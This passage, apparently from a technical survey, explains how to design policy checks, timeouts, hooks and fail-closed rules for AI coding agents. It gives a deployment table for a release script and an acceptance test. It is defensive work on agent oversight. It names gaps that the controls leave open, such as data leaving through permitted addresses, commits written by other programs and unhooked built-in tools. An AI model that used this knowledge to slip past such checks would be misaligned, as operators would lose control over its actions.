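*PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a filter that checks a coding agent's prompts for confidential data. The filter blocks a prompt if its classifier times out, returns an error or gives an unclear answer, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. Blocking is the right choice for a single prompt, but if the classifier fails often, developers will probably look for a way to turn the filter off.

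Stopping can also be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents that control robots, adopts a fail-closed design but acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work. Stopping a software agent halfway through restoring a broken service poses a similar problem. Where possible, the check should cover the whole operation before its first step, so that a refusal leaves the system unchanged.

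For most agents, the fourth question above is a sensible basis for deciding how each check should fail. Checks on actions that are irreversible, or whose effects nobody can determine, should fail closed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes this approach to general shell commands and unreviewed tools. In a coding agent, such a check would refuse `./release.sh` until someone described what the script does. Checks that only add a record, or that cover changes the operator can discard, can fail open with an alert.

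### Timeouts and late answers

A frozen service may accept a request and never reply, so every check needs a time limit. A limit that is too short turns ordinary slowness into an outage, while one that is too long leaves the agent idle. Oathpost's client waits two seconds and PolicyGuard waits ten, while most Claude Code hooks allow ten minutes.

Shaw tested the policy service with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, freezes and a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, 4,548 decisions (3.6% of all decisions) arrived after the client's two-second limit. If the client fails closed, a late "allow" does no harm, because the client has already refused the call. If it fails open, a late "deny" arrives after the call has started, so the slow check has become asynchronous.

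Because Oathpost saves each decision before sending it, a late answer can also leave an "allow" in the log for a call that the client refused. For roles set to fail closed, no call ran without a recorded approval in 17,810 calls through the client, including some made while the policy service, database or cache was down. That guarantee limits throughput. On the test laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before the slowest 1% took longer than half a second. At 300 calls a minute each, about 12 agents would reach that limit.

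Retries need a limit too. If a hook tries three times and the client beneath it tries three times for each attempt, one call can produce nine requests to a service that is already failing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a single limit on the time and attempts for each failure, with no layer repeating another layer's retries.

A check that waits for a person also needs a rule for when no one answers. AARM lets a check suspend an action when the check lacks the information to decide, but the system must refuse the action by default if time runs out. AARM also caps the number of suspended actions in a session.

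### Hosted agents

A company that uses an agent such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot on the vendor's servers controls neither the harness nor the host. It can enforce its own policy only if the vendor provides a hook that calls the company's policy service before each tool runs. According to Errico, the hook must keep the tool from starting until the policy service responds, be able to block or change the call, send the service enough context to decide, export a record, and offer the option of refusing the call if the service times out.

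Even with all of this in the contract, the customer has to trust that the hook covers every tool and that the vendor's software enforces the hook's response. The customer can test this for tools it runs itself by refusing a call and confirming in the tool's own log that the call never arrived. For the vendor's built-in tools, the customer may have only the vendor's record to check.

A managed platform can check every call and still lack the user's identity. Surapani and colleagues studied the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, where each call passes through Amazon's permission system with a credential that identifies the agent's role but not the person who gave it the task. The platform can therefore enforce a rule that this role may publish packages, but it needs more information to enforce a rule that only a package's owner may publish it.

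If the vendor offers no suitable hook, the customer can still put a check in its own tools and services. A hosted agent that can publish only through the customer's `publish` server has to follow that server's rules, whatever happens on the vendor's side. The customer can't control what the agent does with built-in tools, so it should not give those tools its credentials.

### A deployment for `release.sh`

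Suppose the operator controls the harness, the host and the network. The script still runs the tests and makes the commit, but a `publish` tool on a separate server now uploads the package. That server holds the token and builds the package from the approved commit.

| Rule | Placement | If the check fails | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only the version and commit that the user approved | The `publish` server, which compares each call with the approval record | Refuse; an unanswered request expires after 15 minutes | The user may approve a bad commit |
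| No releases during a freeze | A dispatch hook, with the same rule on the `publish` server | Both refuse | Someone has to keep the dates correct |
| No commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit | A kernel rule | The agent doesn't start unless the rule passes a test | Other programs can write commits, and weak tests still pass |
| No direct uploads to the registry | Egress blocked by default, with read-only registry access through a decrypting proxy | No proxy, no connection | Data can leave through permitted addresses, such as the code repository |
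| No scheduled jobs on the host | A container that can't reach the host's scheduler | The agent doesn't start without the container | A pushed commit may start a job on the build service |
| Log ordinary tool calls | A hook that sends records outside the sandbox | Continue, note the gap and alert the operator | Some calls during an outage may be missing |

The freeze rule appears in both the hook and the server because the hook stops the agent early and gives it a reason, while the server's check still applies if the call arrives by another route. The harness should also apply firm refusals before it asks for approval, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends, so that it never asks the user to approve a release that the freeze would block.

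The kernel rule is the hardest to make fail closed. A policy server can refuse a call it receives, but if the kernel program never loaded, nothing enforces its rule, so the agent's start depends on a test. It also helps that a bad commit is reversible. To protect the release, the `publish` server could run the tests on the approved commit in its own clean environment, and the kernel rule would then mainly save time.

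If logging fails here, the agent can continue, because the log covers work inside the sandbox. For the `publish` call, the server should save a record before the release and refuse the release if it can't save one. An operator with time to build only one row should choose the first and keep the publishing token where the agent can't access it.

### An acceptance test

The operator can test the deployment with a harmless package and a private test registry. The evidence should come from the registry, the file system or a test server, because actions that bypass a check don't appear in its log.

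1. **A call that must be denied.** Ask the agent to publish a version that nobody approved. The registry should receive nothing, and the log should name the rule. Repeat the call with unusual but valid arguments, which would have exposed the fault in Oathpost's hook.
2. **The policy service switched off.** Stop the service and try an approved release, then repeat the test with the service frozen. Both attempts should end in a refusal within the time limit. The release should not go ahead by itself when the service returns.
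3. **A newly added tool.** Connect a harmless tool that no rule mentions. The harness should refuse it until someone has reviewed it.
4. **An effect inside a script.** Add a line to a copy of `release.sh` that contacts a test server outside the permitted list, and approve the script. The server should receive nothing.
5. **A resumed approval.** Approve a release and pause it, then change the version before resuming. In a second run, start a release freeze during the pause. Both releases should fail. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a component that sends a request back for a new decision whenever the policy has changed since its approval. In a third run, stop the agent while a request is waiting for approval, and confirm that nobody can approve it afterwards.

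A system that refuses everything would pass all five tests, so the operator should also run an ordinary release from start to finish and confirm that it succeeds. Updates can rename tools, change defaults or stop a kernel program from loading, so the tests are worth repeating after each update.
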